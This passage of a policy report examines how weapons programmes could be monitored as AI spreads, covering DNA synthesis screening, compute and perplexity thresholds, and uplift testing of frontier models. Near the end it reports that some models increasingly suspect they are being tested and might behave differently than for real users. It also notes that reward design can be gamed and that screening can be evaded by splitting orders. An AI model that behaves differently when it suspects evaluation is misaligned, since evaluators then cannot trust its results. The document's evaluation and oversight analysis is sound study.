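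Until members reach an agreement, the main international tool is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, under which experts investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. They can investigate only after an alleged attack and cannot search for a programme. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the mechanism's rules, which date from 1989, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A review could modernise the rules, but it would also let governments reopen a procedure that could later be used to investigate them.

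### Distinguishability and integration

Politics only partly explains why nuclear and chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons have none. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to two features of the technology: distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the weapon from its civilian form, and integration, which is how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see more to be sure what a technology is for when it is less distinguishable, and they learn more unrelated secrets in the process when it is more integrated.

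*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and visible from outside. But a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Nuclear material is more like a silo, because few businesses handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium and instruments can identify both. Inspectors can therefore do a great deal without inspecting most businesses.

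Chemical weapons are a harder case for the theory, because the chemical industry is enormous and still accepted inspection. Distinguishability helps to explain why it did. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors can check only whether a listed chemical is present. They can also set their instruments to report only matches with listed chemicals and hide everything else in the sample. Such physical facts make an agreement easier or harder to reach but don't decide it, and industry's attitude also mattered. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to work out its inspection rules, whereas drug companies resisted the biological weapons protocol.

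An AI model is the hardest case for monitoring because the same weights can tutor a biology student, plan a vaccine trial and advise a weapons team, and because businesses of every kind depend on them. The chips are somewhat easier to monitor. Daley ranks large computing clusters between silos and biotechnology because they are conspicuous industrial sites but mix permitted research, commerce and military work.

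### Where experts expected AI to help

Distinguishability also matters within a weapons programme because AI may help most at the stages that already look like ordinary science. The survey by Bajema and Zarka asked about 150 questions, divided into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Most of the core questions were answered by 29 to 53 specialists for biological weapons, 20 to 42 for nuclear weapons, and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. At the workshop, experts used forecasting methods to sketch plausible near-term scenarios and identify the trends behind them.

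| Weapon | Where experts expected AI to help most | Barriers they expected to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Simulation, component design and more efficient manufacturing | Obtaining and processing plutonium or highly enriched uranium |
| Biological | Early research and design; automated production in well-funded programmes | Unpredictable organisms, laboratory skill, and turning an agent into a usable weapon |
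| Chemical | Predicting toxicity, planning production and finding suppliers | Buying precursors in bulk, safe handling and practical experience |

Respondents saw disinformation and help with planning an attack as the most immediate risks for all three types. They judged AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", which would help people who already had skills and money more than beginners. The study is less consistent about who gains most. Its summary emphasises well-resourced programmes, while its analysis of trends names mid-level actors, such as scientists who know their field but have never built a weapon. The difference matters for monitoring because a state programme has budgets, buildings and staff that an intelligence service can look for, while a few trained scientists may have none of these.

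The argument that novices will still struggle depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully write down. Several experts said that someone who has to ask a model basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers.

Bajema and Zarka base their distinction between capability and intent partly on the record of terrorist groups, which usually prefer familiar weapons such as guns and explosives because they are easier to get and control. They note that biological knowledge has spread for three decades while few groups have gone beyond an interest in it. But biological weapons were difficult to make during that period, and some groups may have lacked interest because they expected to fail. If AI made these weapons somewhat easier to make, this reassuring record would be a poorer guide. Tools that count materials and chips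 also can't detect intent, so monitors can learn about it only from people and their communications.

The experts' overall verdict in September 2025 was that AI had brought an evolution and not yet a revolution. Later evidence has weakened that verdict for biology. In August 2026 the chair of the biological weapons talks drew delegates' attention to reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events. The experts had expected AI to help with design, but many had doubted that the designs would work in real organisms. The argument from tacit knowledge has also lost some force. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, investigated why models had failed to help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A lack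 of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and better models can give more accurate advice.

None of this produces plutonium or solves delivery problems, so "evolution" is still a fair description of the nuclear case and probably of most chemical cases.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The discussion so far concerns states, which sign treaties and file declarations. The best-known non-state group to build chemical or biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and then turned to the nerve agent sarin. It had money, trained scientists, and companies through which it bought chemicals and equipment.

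Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme left many signs. In 1993 people living near the group's building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell while members were spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof. Officials took a sample of the fluid, but scientists did not identify the bacteria in it, a harmless vaccine strain, until years later. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack. Residents near the group's main compound complained of fumes that summer, and the police later found chemical traces of sarin in the soil there. The police were preparing a large raid when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

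Different offices held different pieces of this evidence. Aum's legal status as a religion made the police cautious, and before the subway attack no Japanese law specifically banned making sarin. Security Council resolution 1540 now addresses the lack of such laws. A law gives the police grounds to act, but someone still has to notice the programme. Each signal available today covers one step that Aum had to take, such as buying material, renting equipment or looking for knowledge.

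### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA made to their specification. Suppliers can check these orders through synthesis screening, in which software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for their work, and a specialist reviews doubtful cases. Ordering DNA is one of the few points where a digital design has to pass through a business before it becomes physical.

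US policy on nucleic acid screening has changed repeatedly. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and an executive order then tied screening to research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025 another order required agencies to revise or replace the resulting framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department notice). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

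NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which requires recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA chain, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening software, which must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

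The screening requirement is only a condition of funding, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. Life scientists and AI developers called for such a law in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

In Britain, government guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers screen orders, but it has no legal force. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which becomes binding only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American purchasing rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. The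 rules would have much less effect on suppliers that serve only their own region.

Even universal screening would leave gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that a buyer can divide purchases among suppliers so that none sees the whole (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that laboratories already have many benchtop machines without the new controls, and that scientists can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA at all. Comparing orders with a list also works least well for new designs that resemble nothing on it, so NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that it will get enough.

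### What sellers, AI companies and cloud firms can see

Chemical suppliers can also notice an unusual quantity or a customer with no plausible business. But Aum's front companies gave it a plausible business, and many precursors are so common that a modest order attracts no attention. Export controls do not cover sales within a country. The European Union requires sellers of certain explosives precursors to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, which could be a model for other chemicals. In the United States, a security programme for plants with dangerous chemicals lapsed in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it.

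AI companies can see a programme earlier, while people are still asking questions. Several run classifiers, smaller models that look for requests about weapons, and staff can review an account, close it or refer it to the police. The difficulty is that dangerous users are extremely rare. Suppose that ten million people ask a company's models about biology in a year, and that ten of them want a weapon. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would produce:

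false alarms ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

That is about 1,100 innocent people for each dangerous one. Reviewers can clear many of them quickly, but a careful user may ask only questions a student might ask, split them among several companies, or switch to an open-weight model.

Cloud firms see who rents computing power. The US chip rule of November 2026 also requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Its licensing threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips and applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other places. The rule targets large customers from rival states. A small group renting a few chips to run an existing model would fall far below the threshold, and checking who owns a customer does not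 reveal what the customer is doing.

Combining signals would help more than improving any one of them. In the example above, suppose half of the dangerous users, but only 1% of the 10,000 wrongly flagged ones, had also placed a suspicious DNA order. Investigators who could compare the two lists would be left with about 100 innocent people and four or five dangerous ones, or roughly 22 false alarms for each real case. The real gain would be smaller, because scientists who study pathogens are likely to appear on both lists. Matching the lists would also mean giving the state, or some trusted intermediary, records of what many innocent people had asked and bought.

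The police do most of this joining together, through informants, tips from the public and searches. They can learn about intent, which sellers cannot measure, but they depend on luck or on someone talking. In 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly vacant warehouse and discovered an unlicensed laboratory containing samples labelled as pathogens. Investigators did not establish that anyone there was making a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes an American record of finding such laboratories by accident, and says border agents who seize suspect biological material have no standard procedure for identifying it.

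## Setting a threshold in training compute

Laws and proposals use training compute as a proxy for capability partly because a large training run is hard to overlook, whereas officials may find a small laboratory only by accident. Inspectors could also check a declared figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The developer knows the planned total in advance, so an obligation can take effect before there is a finished model to copy.

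Compute also correlates with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Within a family of models built by the same method, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, with each tenfold increase adding about 0.39 points. That estimate comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. For comparison, the best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year at the time.

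### Estimating a model's compute

Outsiders who know two facts about a model can estimate its training compute without seeing the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

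Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well under half of California's.

The formula can mislead because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure, 4 × 10^24, for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. With all 671 billion, the formula gives 6 × 10^25,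 which wrongly puts the model above the European threshold. An analyst who knew the size of a secret model but not its design could misjudge its training compute by a factor of 18.

### Thresholds in law and in proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold.

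| Source | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
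| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| | | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 | Ban |
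| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposals | 10^25 | Licence |
| | | 10^27 | Ban |

The laws use compute to decide which developers must give the authorities information and do safety work, and none of them bans a model for its size. Under the EU act, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. Neither law in force would do much about a state's own weapons programme, because the EU act exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes and California's law regulates companies.

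The proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas critics of the IAEA's plutonium figure disagree with it by a factor of about eight. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they call their own numbers guesses. They chose low numbers because they expect a threshold that is too high to have far worse consequences than one that is too low. A ban at 10^27 would still allow larger training runs than today's, since the largest had probably just passed 10^26 when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. A ban at 10^24 would stop developers from repeating runs that produced models anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much.

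### A threshold in treaty form

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what a treaty needs besides such a threshold. The draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely, and is not specific to weapons programmes. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions by its technical body.

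Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could use only methods on an approved list. Without the separate limit on further training, a developer could get around these rules by continuing to train an old model. Because chips work faster with less precise numbers, the draft would also require developers to report the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

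To make the ban enforceable, the draft requires every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to stand in a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 5 years

10^22 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

A cluster that escapes monitoring would be too slow for a banned run, but in under three weeks it could finish a run that needs approval. The hardware limit therefore helps enforce the ban, while the lower threshold, for approval, depends largely on developers reporting honestly.

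The draft would do little to stop weapons teams from getting help from existing models, because it lets people keep using them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful technology and the United States' lead, but they consider these losses justified to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. A government that thinks the risk is much lower, or worries mainly about weapons, would have little reason to accept a ban at this level.

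### How a threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, a threshold T meant to catch that capability has to fall at the same rate:

T after t months = T at the start × 2^(−t/h)

A 2024 estimate found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to halve three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, to keep catching the same capability. Most newer estimates point to a faster decline.

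| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 figure, as an illustration | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4.6 to 12 months | 2.8 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

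The range in the safety report also goes back to a 2024 study. The last row comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 FLOP within two years, below the threshold where Scher and colleagues begin monitoring.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is the best documented of the newer ones, but it is still shaky. They first used the Llama families to estimate how much capability increases with compute alone. They then attributed the leading models' remaining progress, about 0.3 points a year, to better methods. Dividing that rate by the first estimate gives the six-fold fall, but the result depends heavily on which Llama family they use. Llama 2 gives a four-fold fall and Llama 3.1 a twenty-fold one, and the full range runs from no fall to a fifty-fold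 one.

A single value of h may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many measured efficiency gains may come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady stream of inventions. Some methods save much more in a large run than in a small one. If so, a group with a small, fixed budget would benefit less than the averages suggest, and a low threshold would decay more slowly than a high one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

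The existing thresholds may already be too high to cover many models from leading developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Most of those models would fall below California's threshold unless the state's way of counting later training adds a lot to their totals.

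Meanwhile, the compute in the largest runs has grown about five-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lawmakers would have to keep raising a threshold meant to cover only the few largest models, but keep lowering one meant to catch a particular danger. After two years at these rates, with h at 8 months, two thresholds that started out equal would differ by a factor of 200. Weapons monitoring needs the lower threshold, which would cover more developers every year.

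Revising the threshold is not enough either, because the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch falls along with it, as Scher and colleagues note. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. After just under four years of progress if h is 8 months, or a little over two if h is 4.6 months, that would be enough to do what takes 10^25 FLOP today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, with compliance verified through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, but expects them to work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. Restricting what scientists may study would be the most intrusive part of the scheme, and it follows directly from using compute as the proxy.

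### Abilities that training compute misses

Besides better training methods, drift can come from running a finished model for longer, which can make it more capable. Reasoning models do this when they work through a problem before answering. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning by a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly two billionths of its training compute. No training threshold would capture this extra computing. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of reasoning may take so much computing that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. Monitoring those clusters would help against a system that runs thousands of copies at once, but much less against a small team that needs good answers to a few hundred questions.

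Reinforcement learning adds abilities after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A legal threshold can count the compute used in this stage, as California's does, but outside analysts who apply the 6ND formula to the original training data will leave it out.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability in a training run that uses far less compute than the threshold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so a team that copies from a stronger model may need even less compute than their figures imply. An agreement could count the larger model's training compute towards the small model's total, but inspectors would have to find out where the training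 data came from.

The thresholds in force also miss specialised biology models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California and its partners published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the European threshold. This is well above the 10^23 that the revoked US order set for biological data, but neither law in force has a separate threshold for biology. Many narrower tools for protein design need less than 10^23. A general threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a great many ordinary language models, so the American order was right to treat biology separately.

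### Limits on computing speed

Some proposals also limit how fast a developer may compute. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) and ban anything above 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s). Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. The revoked US order also set a reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second for single clusters.

Inspectors can check compliance with a speed limit by counting chips before anyone uses them. The limit also sets a minimum time for a forbidden training run. At Aguirre's maximum speed, a developer would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum, it would take a little over three years, giving other governments much longer to notice and respond. A speed limit restricts large-scale inference as well as training, because it applies to every use of the chips.

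A limit on computing speed also becomes less effective over time. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the permitted speed has to fall too, and small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Chips also get faster, so fewer are needed to reach the same speed. A limit low enough to stop a weapons team from running an existing model would also cover ordinary companies and universities.

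Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is a more direct measure of what governments want to know than training compute is. However, testers need access to the model, and results generally come only once it exists and could be stolen. In practice, it works best to use training compute to decide which models to test.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a yardstick that lies between compute and tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token:

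loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, in a text of n tokens it had not seen before. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measure the same thing, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

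OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal code and got about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wrote that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

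Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* attributed the proposal's urgency to a forecast that AI could help to make fundamental advances in training as early as 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" but said developers should use it alongside other evaluations.

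Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a new method produces the same model with a sixth of the operations, its compute falls but its perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity limit would still catch it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on this comparison. The employee was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because gains in efficiency appear to account for much of the recent acceleration.

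Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, chiefly because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models were reported by IT之家. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI builds with the method of Ho and colleagues.

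| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the number, and that a limit on pretraining alone would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways.

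Pachocki had already acknowledged part of this. According to The Vanguard USA, he writes in the essay that written reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, that developers test on different data, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gains in capability that perplexity, as a proxy, does not capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to them, particularly once a cap has left developers with no way to improve their models except at fixed perplexity. A cap would therefore slow progress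 but not hold capability at a fixed level.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors who work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model to help build its successor. These measures would detect more than perplexity does, but they all require the developer's cooperation.

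Perplexity is less useful than compute when one government is checking another. Inspectors would need the model itself and a test text that neither side had chosen to its own advantage. A state that wanted to stay under a limit would also try to make its model predict badly, which is easy to do. A score on OpenAI's internal code also does not directly measure ability in biology or chemistry. Both proposals concern voluntary restraint among companies, and no government has adopted either.

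### What a crossed threshold can justify

The IAEA has been able to keep the same plutonium threshold for decades because nuclear physics does not change. But the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If it halves every 8 months (h = 8 months), a compute threshold has to fall by a factor of eight every two years to keep tracking the same capability.

An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, and California's technology department is due to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. Revision would be harder between rival states. Daley expects disputes over when a gain in efficiency has made an agreed threshold obsolete, and warns that opponents could present political objections as engineering requirements. In the draft by Scher and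 colleagues, either the United States or China could veto a revision. Governments could instead agree on a schedule of automatic reductions, but they would have to choose a value of h, and published estimates range from two months to a year or more.

These problems matter less if crossing a threshold leads only to questions. Daley treats compute as a workable near-term warning indicator, and on that basis an error in either direction is tolerable. If the threshold is somewhat too low, inspectors spend time on harmless models, and if it is somewhat too high, they start asking questions later than they should. A declared run above the threshold is a good reason to ask what the model is for, how well the developer protects its weights, and who will test it.

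Crossing a compute threshold would be a poor reason for sanctions or an attack, because the number of operations does not measure what a model can do for a weapons team. A company could use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a better translator, while a weapons team could download an open-weight model and do no training. Somebody has to test either model to find out whether it gives real help with a weapon.

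## Testing whether a model helps with weapons work

A model helps with weapons work only if a person or team does better with the model than without it. Testers call this improvement uplift. To measure it, they choose a task, a group of users and a baseline, which is usually what similar people achieve with ordinary internet access. Leading AI companies now test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release. But *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, stresses that the methods are still changing fast.

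Nobody can safely test for the outcome that matters, a working weapon, so testers measure something less dangerous instead. The methods below are ordered from the cheapest and least realistic to the most realistic.

| Method | What testers measure | Baseline | What a high result implies | What a low result implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Answers to written questions | Specialists' scores | The model has relevant knowledge | The model is probably a poor adviser |
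| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' ratings of the model's help with a weapons scenario | The specialists' own knowledge | Some experts find the advice useful | These experts got little from it, though others might get more |
| Long agent task | Whether the model completes many steps of design or analysis on a computer | A preset mark, or professionals' results | The model can do that stage largely alone | It failed somewhere, perhaps only for lack of good tools |
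| Uplift trial on paper | Plans or answers by people with and without the model | People with internet access only | The model improves planning, but nobody has carried out the plans | The model adds little to a web search |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Physical results | People with internet access only | The model gives practical help | Any effect is small, provided that the trial was large enough |

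### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which virologists often learn from colleagues. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 with images, and leaves out openly hazardous material. A score therefore reflects knowledge that could matter for misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack. A related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

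Experts averaged 22% on the VCT, even though each answered only questions matched to their field. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 58% for that model, 55% for Claude Opus 5 and 59% for Claude Mythos 5. With an older version of the test software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so gaps of a few points mean little. All three models scored far above the experts, which limits what the benchmark can still show. A low score would be reassuring, because a model that knows less than a specialist is unlikely to replace one, but a high score shows only that the model can answer once an expert has asked the question.

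### Expert ratings and long tasks

In red-teaming for weapons risks, specialists try to develop a dangerous scenario with the model and then rate its help. They usually work with a version trained not to refuse, to measure ability rather than safeguards. Anthropic's scale for uplift runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people besides world-leading experts could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given a model a 4.

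When chemists disagree this much about the same model, its rating depends heavily on who questions it. Red-teaming also has no control group, so reviewers have to guess what they would have managed without the model. It is more useful for learning how a model fails. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it presented guesses as figures, made errors of a factor of ten, and produced plans that were too optimistic until somebody challenged them. The model corrected mistakes when users objected, but users who didn't know enough to object carried the mistakes forward.

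Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks in which it worked alone with software tools, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set in advance as notable. Another test compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology on a problem in designing RNA sequences. The model's average over eight attempts beat at least three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. The data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic treats the result as an early indicator and considers these skills necessary but not sufficient for designing a new biological agent. It also plans to drop an older test of whether a model's DNA designs would get past synthesis screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell.

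Some newer tasks resemble research more closely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another evaluation, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra carries out part of a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms, but only in simulation.

Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI reported the same tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that recognises a weapons test might behave differently in it than it would for a real user.

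### Trials of planning and knowledge

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with a control group who don't. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet earned 25% of the available marks on average, while plans by people who also had Opus 4 earned 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The marks measured the quality of the written plans, which nobody tried to carry out. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out, after this trial, red-teaming and several automated tests, that the model gave dangerous help, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3.

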